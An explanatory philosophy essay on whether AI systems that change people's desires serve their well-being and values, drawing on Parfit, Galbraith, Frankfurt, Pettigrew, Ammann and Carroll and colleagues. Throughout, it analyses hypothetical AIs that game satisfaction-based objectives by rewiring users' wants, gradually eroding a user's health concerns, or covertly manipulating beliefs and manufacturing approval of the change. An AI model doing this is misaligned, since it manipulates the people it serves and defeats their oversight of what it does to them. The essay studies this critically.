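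The third column shows Fehige's view, antifrustrationism. It gives an AI no reason to create desires, but under it, deleting an unmet desire is just as good as satisfying it. The view will appeal to someone who objects to the rewiring machine because it fills people with a new passion for the ground, but an AI built on it could leave people wanting nothing at all and still get the highest possible score, 0. If people kept even one frustrated wish not to have been rewired, though, no number of new satisfactions could make up for it, so the machine would have to remove that wish as well.

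Many philosophers reject Fehige's view for reasons unrelated to machines. As Dietz points out, it implies that a perfectly satisfied life is no better than never having existed, and that a life with a single frustrated desire is worse. Fehige accepts this, but few others want to. Creating a desire can also seem to benefit someone in everyday cases, as in Heathwood's example of introducing a friend to a hobby or a dish that they come to love. And most of us think death would be bad for a carefree teenager, even one with no particular desires about the distant future. A proactive theorist can explain this by pointing to the satisfied desires the teenager would have gone on to have. It is harder to explain if only existing desires count.

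If those examples are right, then an AI can sometimes benefit people by giving them new desires, and the fourth column can't be a complete account of well-being. But a new hobby usually also brings pleasure, skill and company, so it is hard to tell how much of the benefit comes from the desire and its satisfaction. Parfit designed his drug example to leave only the desire and its satisfaction, which seem to be worth very little on their own.

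### How to leave created desires out

The view in the fourth column is the only one on which rewriting people gains nothing, so it would be convenient to turn it into a workable theory. Dietz tries several ways and finds serious problems with each. The difficulty is that a created desire seems to count once it exists, as with the hypnotised woman and her book. For some people, it even seems to count before it exists. If a bystander learns that somebody is about to hypnotise her and can't prevent it, the bystander would still do her good by ordering the book now.

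One proposal is to count only desires the person has at the time of judgment. This excludes desires a machine might create tomorrow, but it also excludes ordinary future desires, so it can't explain why it is good for a young person to save money they will want when they are old.

Dietz's own best attempt at an answer makes the benefit of satisfying a new desire depend on who is judging and when. Satisfying the desire doesn't count as a benefit for an agent deciding whether to create it, because the desire exists only if the agent chooses to create it. It does count for everyone else, and for the agent afterwards. A machine deciding whether to rewire people therefore couldn't count their resulting satisfaction as a benefit. Once it had rewired them, anyone deciding how to treat them should go by what they now want.

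But this means that a person has no single level of well-being. An onlooker could correctly judge that the machine was making people better off while the machine correctly judged that it wasn't. People with no control over the change should regard it in advance as a benefit. Dietz finds this a strange result for a view meant to respect their existing attitudes, and doesn't recommend the view.

Dale Dorsey has proposed keeping the account of well-being as it is and changing the account of what people have reason to do. On his account, as reported by Dietz, a person has a self-interested reason to do whatever promotes the things they want independently of that action. Dorsey imagines an athlete with Olympic ambitions who can expect mixed success. The athlete could take a pill that would make him want only to be competent at shuffleboard, which he would easily achieve. Dorsey grants that the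 pill would leave him with greater well-being, but still thinks that taking it would be a terrible tragedy and that the athlete has reason not to.

Dietz accepts that the athlete shouldn't take the pill, but thinks the case counts against Dorsey's other claim. If settling for shuffleboard would be a tragedy for the athlete, the pill would seem to make him worse off. *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments* describes a similar pill, which would make a happy person abandon their goals, career and loved ones but raise their lifetime satisfaction, and concludes that taking it could be worse for someone who would rather honour their present attachments. A committed proactive theorist has to reply that our horror at these pills is a poor guide to well-being, perhaps because we imagine the shuffleboard player still secretly longing for the Olympics.

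### Whether lost desires still count

The second premise refers to "the person's desires" after the change. If desires the person used to have still count, the premise may be false, because the machine has left many of them unsatisfied.

Some desires no longer need satisfying once we lose them. Someone who wants ice cream this evening usually wants it only if they still feel like it then, and serving it to them otherwise does them no good. Parfit describes such desires as conditional on their own persistence. A parent's desire for their children to be safe is different. The parent wants the children to be safe even if the parent stops caring, and would be appalled at an offer to remove the concern instead of the danger.

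In his appendix, Parfit imagines that he has tried to be a good parent and is now an exile who will never hear from his children again. Because of his mistakes in bringing them up, one becomes unemployable, another has a breakdown and a third becomes a petty thief. On what he calls the Success Theory, which counts all of a person's desires about their own life, this is bad for him even though he never learns of it, because one of his strongest desires was to be a successful parent. He adds that it can't matter whether he is alive when this happens, since his death would only ensure that he never finds out, and his ignorance was already irrelevant.

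If a desire can still count after its owner dies, perhaps it can also count after a machine removes it. An important difference is that the parent whose desire the machine removed now wants something else, while the dead parent never stopped wanting to have been a good parent.

Philosophers disagree about whether satisfying or frustrating a desire that a living person no longer has can affect that person's welfare. Heathwood holds that getting something benefits a person only if they want it when they get it. On that view, the rewired parent loses nothing when the old desire is frustrated. Dorsey (2013), in *Desire-Satisfaction and Welfare as Temporal*, describes someone who in 2010 wants to climb Mount Everest in 2012, but who by 2012 dreads the climb and has to make it anyway. He argues that a satisfied desire benefits a person at the time they have the desire, so the climb can make the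 person better off in 2010. On his view, what happens to the children after the rewiring could make the parent's earlier life worse.

Krister Bykvist's *Prudence for Changing Selves* (2006) considers people who know they will prefer being single if they marry and being married if they stay single. He concludes, among other things, that when you decide whether to choose a life, it doesn't matter how you would have felt about it if you had never led it. This rules out counting the horror that people would have kept feeling about life with rewired desires if the machine had left them unchanged. But the horror they actually felt before the change isn't obviously irrelevant, because it was part of the life they led.

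Parfit acknowledges that if past desires count, and a desire matters more the longer a person has had it, old desires may outweigh new ones. Suppose that from age 20 to 60 a woman wants to remain a nun, with a strength of 5, and then she loses her faith and wants just as strongly to leave. Multiplying strength by years gives her old desire a weight of 200. After a year the new one has a weight of 5, and it won't equal the old one until she is 100, but few people would say she should stay in the convent until then.

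One can avoid this by giving past desires a little weight, or by counting only some of them. But no rule based on timing alone can distinguish the nun from the rewired parent, because both wanted something unconditionally for years and then stopped. If the parent's old desire still counts and the nun's doesn't, the reason must involve how each of them stopped wanting it.

### Wants created by whatever satisfies them

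The economist John Kenneth Galbraith raised a similar problem about advertising and mass production in *The Dependence Effect*, a chapter of *The Affluent Society* (1958). He imagined a man whom demons attack every morning, filling him with a passion for silk shirts on some days and for chamber pots or orange squash on others. People would have every reason to applaud an effort to find him these things. But if the man had cultivated the demons himself, and satisfying the passion stirred them to greater effort, he might wonder whether he needed more goods or fewer demons.

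Galbraith thought a society could have an admirable case for satisfying wants with bizarre, frivolous or even immoral origins. But he objected when the process of satisfying wants also creates them. He said that someone who then cites those wants to show how urgent production is is like an onlooker who applauds a squirrel for keeping up with a wheel that the squirrel is turning.

Hayek replied that Galbraith's conclusion doesn't follow. Nobody would want novels if nobody had ever written any, so literature also creates the want that it satisfies. Hayek argued that, by Galbraith's reasoning, literature and every other art would be worth little. Schools deliberately teach children to like poetry, and we don't think less of the taste because it was taught. *Steve Jobs and John Kenneth Galbraith on the Dependence Effect*, a post from the Independent Institute, makes the same point with the iPhone,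 which people began to want only when Apple showed it to them.

Hayek is right that a want can matter even if the thing that satisfies it also created it. But many people value his examples for reasons besides wanting them, such as the pleasure of reading Jane Austen or what a reader learns from her. Nobody has such a reason to value the injections in Parfit's case, where the morning craving is much like Galbraith's demons. Galbraith's argument still applies to anyone who defends a product solely on the ground that people want it, when the product itself created that want.

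Galbraith and Hayek also disagreed about how much producers control. Hayek wrote that Galbraith's conclusions would have some validity if a producer could deliberately determine what consumers want, but he didn't believe that any producer could. He argued that each producer is one influence among many, competing with rivals who pull the consumer in other directions, and that even a consumer exposed to only one producer would soon be influenced more by the example of other people.

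Hayek's defence depends on facts about markets in 1961. A recommender system that competes for attention with several others and with a person's friends may still be in roughly the position he described. Muehlhauser and Helm's rewiring machine meets the condition under which he was ready to concede, because it determines everybody's wants and leaves no unchanged neighbours to set a different example. An assistant that someone talks to all day, and that chooses most of what they see, would fall between these two cases.

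### Adapting to what is available

People also change their own desires to fit the world, usually without meaning to. In Aesop's fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. Jon Elster used the fable as the model for adaptive preferences in *Sour Grapes* (1983). He asked why a society should be judged by how well it satisfies people's wants when a lack of options may have shaped those wants. He distinguished this unconscious process from deliberately training oneself to want what one can get. He also thought that an adaptive preference tends to reverse when the options change, whereas a preference formed by experiencing both alternatives tends to last. If the fox wants the grapes as soon as somebody lowers the branch, his earlier dislike did not come from learning anything about them.

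The economist Amartya Sen made the problem central to his criticism of measuring well-being by desires or happiness. People in lasting poverty may learn to take pleasure in small mercies and to want only what seems possible, so a measure based on their desires understates their deprivation. Martha Nussbaum, in *Women and Human Development* (2000), describes women in a desert area of Andhra Pradesh who were badly nourished and had no reliable supply of clean water, but apparently felt no anger about it until a government programme encouraged them to. They then demanded water, electricity and a health visitor from the local authorities.

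On any simple count of satisfied and frustrated desires, the programme at first made those women worse off, because it gave them desires that nobody was yet meeting. On Fehige's view, the arrival of clean water only removed the frustration the programme had created, unless it also helped satisfy other desires, such as the women's desire for their children to be well. Nussbaum and Sen reject the first premise, concluding that we should judge how people are doing by what they are able to do and be, and not only by what they want. A desire theorist may instead say that clean water served desires the women had all along, or that they would have wanted it if they had known more.

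Adapting one's desires is not always a symptom of deprivation. In Zinke's example, a teenager called Ann longs to be a pop star but has a terrible voice that lessons won't improve. Her parents would do well to interest her in painting, or perhaps in punk music. Zinke cites Donald Bruckner's *In Defense of Adaptive Preferences* (2009) to support the view that Ann herself should adapt. Bruckner argues that it is often not irrational to come to prefer what is available, and that satisfying such a preference can promote a person's good if the person would endorse it on reflection. People who have lost the use of their legs and taken up new interests may say that their lives are going well, and it would be presumptuous to dismiss this because their interests changed to suit their circumstances.

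Bruckner's defence fits cases like Ann's voice, where nobody can remove the obstacle, but the authorities could have done something about the villagers' lack of water. The cooking robot that blocks the plates until its partner learns to love onions is itself the obstacle. Its partner may be content, and a theory based only on present desires leads to the same conclusion about the partner as about Ann.

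Zinke suggests, as an illustration, the rule that we should satisfy people's existing desires first and change them only if that is impossible. This rule would permit Ann's parents to act and forbid the robot's trick. But Zinke doesn't think a preference utilitarian can justify it. If only the amount of satisfaction matters, there is no reason to give existing desires priority, and any reason one might offer seems to appeal to autonomy or to being the author of one's own desires. The rule might also permit more than it seems to, since Muehlhauser and Helm expect the machine to rewire people on the grounds that no world can satisfy all of people's existing desires.

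### Being better off and having one's values satisfied

Whether the reshaped person is better off depends on the theory of well-being. On a summative theory, they often are. On a global theory, they are if the AI also changes how they judge their lives. If only their original desires count, they are no better off, but every known version of that view has serious problems. It seems reasonable to leave open the possibility that some reshaped people, such as households whose desires were changed so that they love lentils, are better off.

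Even so, this would not show that the person's values had been satisfied, because a person's values can be satisfied without benefiting them. Parfit imagines meeting a stranger who seems to have a fatal disease, and strongly wanting the stranger to be cured. They never meet again, and the stranger later recovers without Parfit knowing. His desire is satisfied, but he finds it implausible that his own life has gone better as a result. Much of what people value is like this. They want rain forests to survive, prisoners to go free and their grandchildren to flourish after they are dead, but not as a way of improving their own lives.

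Conversely, reshaping may make a person better off without securing what she valued. Suppose a mother is sick with worry because her son is working in a war zone. An AI could either get him out or remove her concern for him and give her a passion for gardening, together with a garden. If it removes her concern, she sleeps well and spends her days doing something she loves. A summative theorist will say she is better off than before, and may be right, but her son, whose safety she valued, is still in the war zone.

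## Whether the changed person's approval settles the matter

A defender of the AI that removed the mother's concern for her son might suggest asking her about it. If she says she is glad to be rid of the worry, it can seem presumptuous for anyone else to object on her behalf.

Carroll and colleagues raise the same issue with the example of Alice, whose assistant soothed her health worries until she was content to eat badly. They ask whether to defer to the final Alice, who approves of this, or to the initial Alice, who might be horrified.

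A person can endorse a change in their own desires before or after it happens. A third kind of endorsement is the one they would give if they knew the relevant facts and reasoned well about them, which is roughly what "idealised reflection" means.

Judging the change by what Alice says beforehand would protect her from the assistant. But the same rule would block any change that people resist at first and are later right to be glad of, and it would allow changes that they ask for and come to hate. In a case that Carroll and colleagues adapt from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. If it did, he would come to dislike the life he had wanted.

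Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed a test for the legitimacy of nudges, which steer people's choices by changing how the options are presented without removing any of them. As Pettigrew (2022) paraphrases it in *Nudging for changing selves*, a nudge is legitimate if the person would assent to it afterwards, given time to reflect, all the evidence, and freedom from irrational habits of thought.

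For Alice, this means telling the final Alice all the facts about diet and disease. She might be alarmed, which would show that her contentment depended on ignorance. But she might understand the facts and still prefer crisps, because she cares very little about how she will feel at seventy. Her approval would then count only if caring so little about the future is rational, and Pettigrew points out that economists and philosophers disagree about that. Somebody would have to settle that question before consulting the idealised Alice. They would also have to decide which Alice to idealise, since the same facts would probably strengthen the initial Alice's resolve.

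### Wanting to have the desires one has

In 1971 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt suggested a way to tell which of a person's desires are their own. People have first-order desires, such as the desire to take a drug, and second-order desires about those desires, such as the desire not to want the drug. Frankfurt gave the most importance to cases where someone wants a particular desire to be the one that moves them to act.

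Frankfurt compared three addicts who all crave the same drug and cannot resist it. The first hates the craving and fights it, so when he gives in, he can meaningfully say that a force other than his own moved him. The second has no view about which of his desires should win. The third is delighted to be an addict and would try to revive his craving if it began to fade. Frankfurt held that this willing addict takes the drug of his own free will, because he wants the desire that moves him. Talbert (2009), in *Implanted Desires, Self-Formation and Blame*, says the willing addict has made his will his own by endorsing it.

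Frankfurt was writing about free will and responsibility, but his account could also serve as a test for reshaping. A new desire would count as a person's own if they want it to move them. This gives the plausible answer that a craving for Parfit's drug would not be your own, since you would go on regretting the addiction. The final Alice passes the test, because she likes eating what she eats and is glad to have stopped fretting.

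But a capable system could install the approving desire along with the first. In *Walden Two*, a novel by the psychologist B. F. Skinner, the members of a community can do whatever they want because their upbringing has conditioned them to want only what they can have or do. In Robert Kane's discussion, which McKenna (2014) quotes in *Resisting the Manipulation Argument*, they are content with themselves and have the wills they want to have, and the founder calls the community "the freest place on earth". Kane replies that in a deeper sense their wills are not their own, because their controllers created their purposes.

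A person who resents their new desires has a frustrated wish not to have them. An objective based on satisfaction therefore rewards an AI for making the person approve of the change, the same approval that would vindicate it.

Gary Watson raised a more general objection to Frankfurt in 1975. If a first-order desire counts as the person's own only when they have a second-order desire to act on it, it is unclear why the second-order desire should count as their own either. It is one more desire, and the person might not care whether it prevails. Appealing to a third-order desire raises the same problem. Frankfurt's answer was that a person can commit themselves decisively to a desire, after which no further question arises. Watson thought that this either stopped the regress arbitrarily or showed that commitment, rather than a higher-order desire, makes a desire the person's own.

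Watson instead distinguished desiring something from valuing it. A squash player who is losing badly may want to hit his opponent in the face with the racquet without seeing anything good in it. On this view, a person's values are the ends and principles they would defend when calm and not deceiving themselves. By this stricter test, Alice's contentment conflicts with her values if she would still defend a long and healthy life as worth having, even if she approves of her contentment at dinner.

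The stricter test fails in the same way if the system changes her values too. Watson observed that people can reject some of their values only from the standpoint of others that they keep. Someone whose values have all changed at once has no old values left to judge the new ones by, so the more thoroughly the system changes someone, the less likely they are to object. A manipulator can do this without damaging the person's ability to reflect. Weimer (2009) notes in *Beyond History* that the new values could be so central to a person's identity that the person judges everything else by them and seldom questions them.

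### Two people with the same attitudes

Alfred Mele's *Autonomous Agents* (1995) describes two philosophers. Ann works extremely long hours because philosophy matters more to her than almost anything else, and she acquired these values in the ordinary way. Beth is equally talented, but after years of careful thought she has chosen a broader life. Their dean wants Beth to publish more. When persuasion fails, he secretly has brainwashers give her Ann's values overnight. Beth wakes up devoted to philosophy, reflects on this devotion and wholeheartedly approves of it.

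Ann and Beth now have the same relevant attitudes at every level. If autonomy depends only on a person's present state of mind, their devotion must be equally autonomous, but most people want to say that only Ann's devotion is her own. This leads many philosophers towards historical accounts, on which autonomy also depends on how a person came to have an attitude. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* reports wide agreement that brainwashing undermines self-government, but no consensus about why.

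John Christman gave one of the best-known historical accounts in 1991. On his conditions, a person is autonomous with respect to a desire if:

- they did not resist its development when attending to that process, or would not have resisted if they had attended to it;
- their lack of resistance was not due to anything that inhibits self-reflection;
- the reflection was minimally rational and involved no self-deception.

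In *Defending Historical Autonomy* (1993), Christman extended the idea from desires to values and character traits. The extended version distinguishes Beth from the other philosopher, because Beth would have fought the brainwashers if she had known about them.

The conditions are harder to apply when the change is slow. Suppose Alice's concern for her health starts at 10, and she would object to any conversation that lowered it by more than 1 point from its current level. An assistant that lowers it by half a point in each of 16 conversations leaves it at 2. Alice would have refused the whole change at the start, but she wouldn't have objected to any single step, because she would have judged each one with the level of concern that the earlier steps had left her.

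Christman later replaced his account with one based on how a person would respond now. An attitude is autonomous only if the person would not feel alienated from it after sustained reflection, including reflection on how they acquired it. Weimer objects that this response still depends on the person's present state of mind. If Beth learns what the dean did, she may be grateful to him, because she now cares most about philosophy.

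Mele himself asks whether the change bypassed the person's capacity to control their mental life, including the ability to assess and revise their values. As Weimer reports his account, a person is compelled to have an attitude if, among other things, they acquired it in a way that bypassed these capacities and are now practically unable to get rid of it. The changes made by Muehlhauser and Helm's rewiring machine seem to meet both conditions. The change in Alice may meet neither, since she heard everything her assistant said, could have disagreed, and can probably still change her mind. A historical account may therefore provide no objection to the assistant's soothing, even though it clearly condemns the rewiring.

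A desire can have a good history and still be outside a person's control. Mele imagines an addiction specialist who, after careful thought, makes herself a heroin addict to study the craving firsthand. She later judges the experiment too dangerous and tries to stop, but can't. She approved of the desire before she had it, so her case is a reason not to treat consent given in advance as permanent.

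Mele (2025) argues in *Moral Responsibility* that responsibility requires only the absence of a certain kind of history. He describes an exceptionally nice person, who worked hard to become nice, waking up with a ruthless killer's values, which somebody implanted overnight. Intuitively, this person is not responsible for what they do that morning. But Mele won't say that people must have built up their values through their own past actions to be responsible, because he can't rule out a being who comes into existence fully formed and is responsible for the first thing it does.

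Not every implanted attitude seems to matter. Mele describes Phil, a kind man who believes, on philosophical grounds, that nobody deserves praise or blame. One night somebody implants the opposite belief in him, and the next morning he spends several hours helping to build a house for charity, as he often does. Mele expects that most readers would be hard to persuade that Phil deserves no credit for this. The implant changed what Phil thinks about credit, but he had always cared about helping people.

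### Whether origin makes any difference

Some philosophers deny that Beth's history counts against her. In a passage Mele quotes, Frankfurt writes that if a person is wholeheartedly behind a desire, "it really does not matter how he got that way" as far as moral responsibility is concerned. His only other condition is that the desire fit reasonably well with the rest of the person's psychology.

The debate is largely about an argument by Derk Pereboom, who describes four versions of a man called Plum. In each version, Plum kills Ms White for selfish reasons, endorses the desires he acts on, and can respond to moral reasons. In Case 1, neuroscientists produce his thoughts moment by moment. In Case 2, they programmed him when they created him. In Case 3, his home and community trained him to be selfish when he was too young to resist. In Case 4, he had a normal upbringing in a world where earlier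 causes determine everything that happens. Pereboom argues that Plum isn't responsible in Case 1, that no two neighbouring cases differ in a relevant way, and that Plum is therefore not responsible in Case 4.

McKenna accepts that the cases are alike but starts with Case 4. Plum in that case is as complex as anyone we know, capable of remorse, pride and resentment. The dispute is about whether he is responsible, so an open-minded person should begin by treating that question as open. If the cases are alike, it should stay open in Case 1 as well. McKenna calls this a hard-line reply because he resists the natural judgement that the manipulated man isn't responsible. He concludes only that it isn't clear that Plum lacks responsibility in Case 1.

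Dwayne Moore argues that the leading hard-line replies fail. *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)* (2025) defends a soft-line reply to Case 1, arguing that moment-by-moment control differs from ordinary causation.

The hard-line reply still has a strong point in that every desire has outside causes, so anyone who dismisses Beth's devotion to philosophy because other people caused it has to explain why a strict upbringing is different. Talbert adds that ill will can be real even when manipulation caused it. In another of Mele's stories, manipulation turns a different Beth into a psychological duplicate of the murderer Charles Manson. Talbert therefore thinks that if she injures somebody out of malice, the victim can reasonably resent her.

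Even if the hard-liners are right that the final Alice's desires are fully her own, and other people should treat them that way, this wouldn't clear the assistant of responsibility. Frankfurt himself considered a willing addict whom someone else had deliberately made an addict, and held that both might be fully responsible for the addict's taking the drug. He compared them to two people who flick two switches at the same moment, when either switch alone would have turned on the light.

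The hard-line reply also applies to the initial Alice. If the origin of a desire does not affect whose it is, her horror is as much her own as the final Alice's approval. The reply therefore gives no reason to prefer one to the other.

### Choosing between an earlier and a later self

People also face this conflict without AI. The philosopher L. A. Paul calls an experience transformative if people can learn what it is like only by having it, and it also changes their core preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* gives falling in love for the first time as an example. In *As Judged by Themselves*, Paul and Sunstein (2025) argue that asking whether people are better off by their own judgment gives no unique answer in such cases, because they might be happy with whichever option they chose.

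Pettigrew's main example is adopting a child, and he gives invented values to two versions of the case. The person scores each life as a whole and keeps their original values if they don't adopt.

| Who is scoring | Child-free life | Life as a parent |
|---|---|---|
| Happy case, before the decision | 12 | 8 |
| Happy case, after adopting | 4 | 128 |
| Unhappy case, before the decision | 120 | 128 |
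| Unhappy case, after adopting | 8 | 12 |

Suppose a government nudges the person in the happy case into adopting, and they later say they are very glad. Pettigrew thinks it still seems wrong for the government to have pushed them towards something they didn't want, knowing that this would change what they wanted. The case of Alice and her assistant has the same structure.

Requiring approval both before and after would block that nudge, but it would allow the nudge in the unhappy case. There, the person approves both times because they prefer parenthood by 128 to 120 beforehand and by 12 to 8 afterward. Yet they end up with a life they value at 12 when they could have had one they valued at 120.

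In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), Pettigrew offers a solution. He thinks that a person making a decision acts on behalf of all their past, present and future selves, much as a government acts for citizens who disagree. They should score each possible life by a weighted average of the values their selves would have in that life. Every self should normally get some weight, unless its values are morally abhorrent, but the person may give their present self more.

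If the present self gets a weight of 3/4 and the later self 1/4, parenthood in the happy case scores 3/4 × 8 + 1/4 × 128 = 38, compared with 12 for staying child-free. In the unhappy case it scores 3/4 × 128 + 1/4 × 12 = 99, compared with 120. Pettigrew would allow a nudge only if the weighted scores favour it both before and after. On these weights he would allow the nudge towards adoption in the happy case after all, and forbid it in the unhappy one. Governments would rarely be entitled to nudge people on this basis, because they would first need good evidence of how people weight their different selves.

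The method requires comparing scores from a person's selves at different times, and Carroll and colleagues doubt that existing techniques can do this. It also assumes that whoever does the nudging doesn't control the later self's values, as when a government encourages someone to adopt a child but doesn't choose how much they will love the child.

An AI might be able to choose how strongly the changed person approves. Suppose the initial Alice values a life of healthy eating at 12, and would go on doing so if the assistant left her alone. She values a life of contented bad eating at 0, but the assistant can decide how much the later Alice will value it. With the same weights as before, that life scores 1/4 of the value the later Alice gives it, so it beats healthy eating's 12 if she values it at more than 48. Giving the later Alice less weight raises this threshold but doesn't remove it.

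| Weight on the later Alice | Value she must place on her new life for it to win |
|---|---|
| 1/2 | more than 24 |
| 1/4 | more than 48 |
| 1/10 | more than 120 |
| 1/100 | more than 1,200 |

The initial Alice's horror doesn't remove it either. If she scored the new life at −20 instead of 0, the threshold at a weight of 1/4 would rise from 48 to 108. Asking Alice again after the change adds no protection, because the later Alice will presumably give most weight to herself.

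If nobody can value a life at more than 100, Alice is safe giving the manufactured self a weight of 1/10, but not 1/4. If there is no such limit, she would have to give that self no weight. Pettigrew allows this for abhorrent selves, but a woman who enjoys crisps is not abhorrent. Excluding the manufactured self because of how it came to exist would bring back a historical condition, which the weights were not designed to supply.

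Pettigrew sees a related problem when he considers people who haven't yet decided how to weight their selves. Many liberals hold that people can be autonomous without being the sole authors of their ends, as long as they endorse those ends on reflection. A person whom the government had nudged into parenthood would meet this condition. Pettigrew thinks the nudge would still be wrong, because the other author is the government, or more generally "an actor with very significant power over my life". If he is right, the person's later approval doesn't answer the objection, however sincere and well informed.

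### When approval is evidence

Approval can still be evidence that a change was good if the person would have been less likely to approve of a bad one. Suppose that half the changes an assistant makes to its users' desires are good for them by some independent standard, such as their health. If 90% of users approve of the good changes and 30% approve of the bad ones, then a change that a user approves of has a 75% chance of being good. If the assistant has learned to get 95% of users to approve of either kind of change, the chance stays at 50%, so approval is no longer evidence that the change was good.

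Disapproval can be more informative than approval. If 99% of users approve of good changes and 95% approve of bad ones, approval raises the chance that a change was good only from 50% to 51%, but disapproval lowers it to 17%. We may therefore learn more from the regrets that Sharma and colleagues found among people who had sent AI-written messages than from a much larger number of thumbs up.

The designers of the system partly control how far a person's approval depends on the quality of the change. The approval would be more informative if somebody else collected it and kept it out of the training data. It would also help to ask the person after some months without the system, and to tell them how the change came about and what they might otherwise have wanted.

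These precautions work only if the system left some of the person's values unchanged. Suppose the assistant changed how Alice feels about food but not her hope of seeing her grandchildren grow up. If she learns what her diet is likely to do to her, weighs it against that hope and still approves, her approval deserves to be taken seriously. A music service plausibly leaves most of a listener's values untouched. This is less plausible for an assistant that somebody confides in every day, and the mother's AI removed the concern by which she would have judged it.

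Approval given in advance avoids part of this difficulty, since a change can't have produced approval that came before it. If Alice asks her assistant to help her enjoy vegetables, knows what methods it will use and can stop at any time, her request is good evidence that she values the change. The request is weaker evidence that she will like the result, as Derek's case shows, and weaker still if the assistant spent the previous month persuading her to make it.

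The changed person's approval matters when deciding what to do next, even if it proves nothing about the original change. The final Alice doesn't want her old worries back. Restoring them without her consent would mean changing her desires against her will again, even if the aim were to right a wrong the assistant had done her.

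## Which changes of desire are legitimate

Teachers, therapists and friends change what people want, often on purpose, and few of us object. A teacher may get a bored class to care about history, and a friend who loves hill walking may get others to love it too. If later approval can't distinguish these cases from Alice and her soothing assistant, perhaps the way the change came about can. Historical accounts of autonomy use a person's past to decide whether a desire is their own, but the question here is what the one changing the desire is allowed to do.

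Nora Ammann calls this the problem of legitimate value change. In *The Value Change Problem (sequence)*, a series of forum posts, and *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, a workshop paper, Ammann starts from three premises: human values are malleable, some changes to them are legitimate and others are not, and AI systems are increasingly able to affect how they change. An AI can therefore go wrong by causing illegitimate changes or by preventing legitimate ones. For example, a therapy chatbot built to serve the outlook its client started with might prevent a legitimate change by encouraging unhealthy habits of thought that the client would otherwise have come to question.

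"Legitimate" here describes how a desire changed, not whether the new desire is a good one. Someone can think freely and carefully and still come to want something foolish, much as a properly elected government can pass a bad law. But if a change is legitimate, there is a good case for judging the person's life by the new desires from then on, as many people would for the smoker who has quit. An AI that served those desires would be serving what the person values.

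Ammann compares two people who come to love jazz. One is bored by it but suspects that he is missing something, so he spends weeks listening and going to concerts until he hears what a friend hears in it. The other joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love it. Both end up with the same desire, so the objection to the cult must be to how it produced that desire. Ammann attributes the difference in legitimacy to how far each person directed the process and could have slowed it, stopped it or changed its course. A third person becomes obsessed with jazz after a recommender system shows them a series of videos about it, and Ammann finds this case neither clearly legitimate nor clearly illegitimate.

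### One model, two stories

Carroll and colleagues argue that designers can't recognise an illegitimate change from the mathematics of the situation. They support this by telling a second story about the model they used for Bob and his conspiracy theories.

Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone on the couch. Her AI personal trainer can either nudge her to work out or do nothing. While she is tired, she wants to be left alone. A nudge energises her, and once energised, she wants the trainer to nudge her even at times when she will be tired and won't want it to. Her scores and the rules for moving between the two states are the same as Bob's.

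Many people would side with Bob as he was before the conspiracy theories, but with Diana as she is after the nudge. No rule based only on the numbers can support both judgments. The table shows the best policy under each of the three scoring methods when Bob starts in his natural state and Diana starts tired.

| Desires used for scoring | What the AI does to Bob | What the AI does to Diana |
|---|---|---|
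| Initial | Never shows him conspiracy theories | Never nudges her |
| Real-time, over more than two steps | Always shows him conspiracy theories | Always nudges her |
| Final | Always shows him conspiracy theories | Always nudges her |

If the common intuitions are right, every row gives the wrong answer for one of the two people. A more sophisticated formula wouldn't help, because its inputs would be the same in both cases. A designer who knew which case applied could choose a suitable rule, but a general assistant will encounter both kinds of situation and many others. Carroll and colleagues mention that a social media system might steer people towards or away from hobbies, travel and political parties. Any content it shows will have some influence.

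Carroll and colleagues accept that their result depends partly on what their model leaves out, such as the fact that the conspiracy theories are false. But they doubt that designers could in practice list everything relevant and elicit it from people. Somebody would also have to decide which further facts count. The intuition about Diana is open to question too, because perhaps she has good reason to want an evening on the couch and the trainer should leave her alone.

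### Openness and reasons

Philosophers who write about manipulation have tried to identify the missing facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), a survey by Robert Noggle with a major revision in 2026, sorts most definitions into three groups, which treat manipulation as influence that bypasses reason, as trickery, or as pressure that falls short of coercion. For AI, *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) considers four features: whether the system has an incentive to influence the person, whether it intends to, whether the influence is covert, and whether it does harm. No definition is accepted by everyone, but these proposals suggest several features that might distinguish a good teacher from a machine that reshapes desires.

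Openness is one test of whether a change of desire is legitimate. A therapist who treats a fear of flying explains what the exercises are for, whereas the chatbot that argued against voters' views on basic income hid its purpose. Carroll and colleagues think covertness is probably a prerequisite for manipulation. They classify an influence that people know about as persuasion if people meaningfully assent to it and as coercion if they don't.

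Whether an influence is hidden doesn't seem to settle whether it is legitimate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that nagging, guilt trips and peer pressure are hard to miss, yet people commonly call them manipulative. A good influence can also be hidden, as when a friend plays jazz in the car hoping that you will come to like it, but never mentions the hope.

It is also hard to say what an AI system would have to disclose. Carroll and colleagues note that people may not know how a system makes decisions, how its developers trained it, or even that it is running, and it isn't clear which kind of ignorance matters. Somebody might know that a video service learns from their viewing but not that it has learned to favour tastes that are easy to satisfy. The engineers may not know this either. Asking users whether they noticed any influence is unreliable, because they may misunderstand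 the system and because the question can prompt them to say yes.

The legitimacy of a change in desire may depend on whether whoever causes it offers reasons that the person can assess, though this test may both allow and exclude too much. A history teacher passes it by giving pupils evidence they can check, whereas a subliminal advertisement would give them nothing to check, if it worked as people imagine (it probably doesn't). But someone who wants to keep you off a plane can tell you about several real recent crashes, and you can verify each one and still be misled by the selection. The test also seems too strict for tastes such as a love of jazz, which people rarely acquire through argument alone. Similarly, graphic pictures of what smoking does to the body don't seem clearly manipulative, even though they may contain no new information.

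Trickery accounts handle some of these cases better. On one version, a manipulator tries to give someone a false belief, too much attention to something unimportant, or an emotion that doesn't suit the situation, all of which are faulty states of mind. The talk of plane crashes counts as manipulation because it draws attention to a remote risk. The smoking pictures don't, because fear is appropriate to the danger. But to apply this test to the rewiring machine, we would need to know what makes a desire faulty. The people lying on the ground believe nothing false about the ground or about themselves. To say that the ground isn't worth wanting so much, we would need a standard for desires that doesn't come from the people who have them.

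### Room to refuse and to turn back

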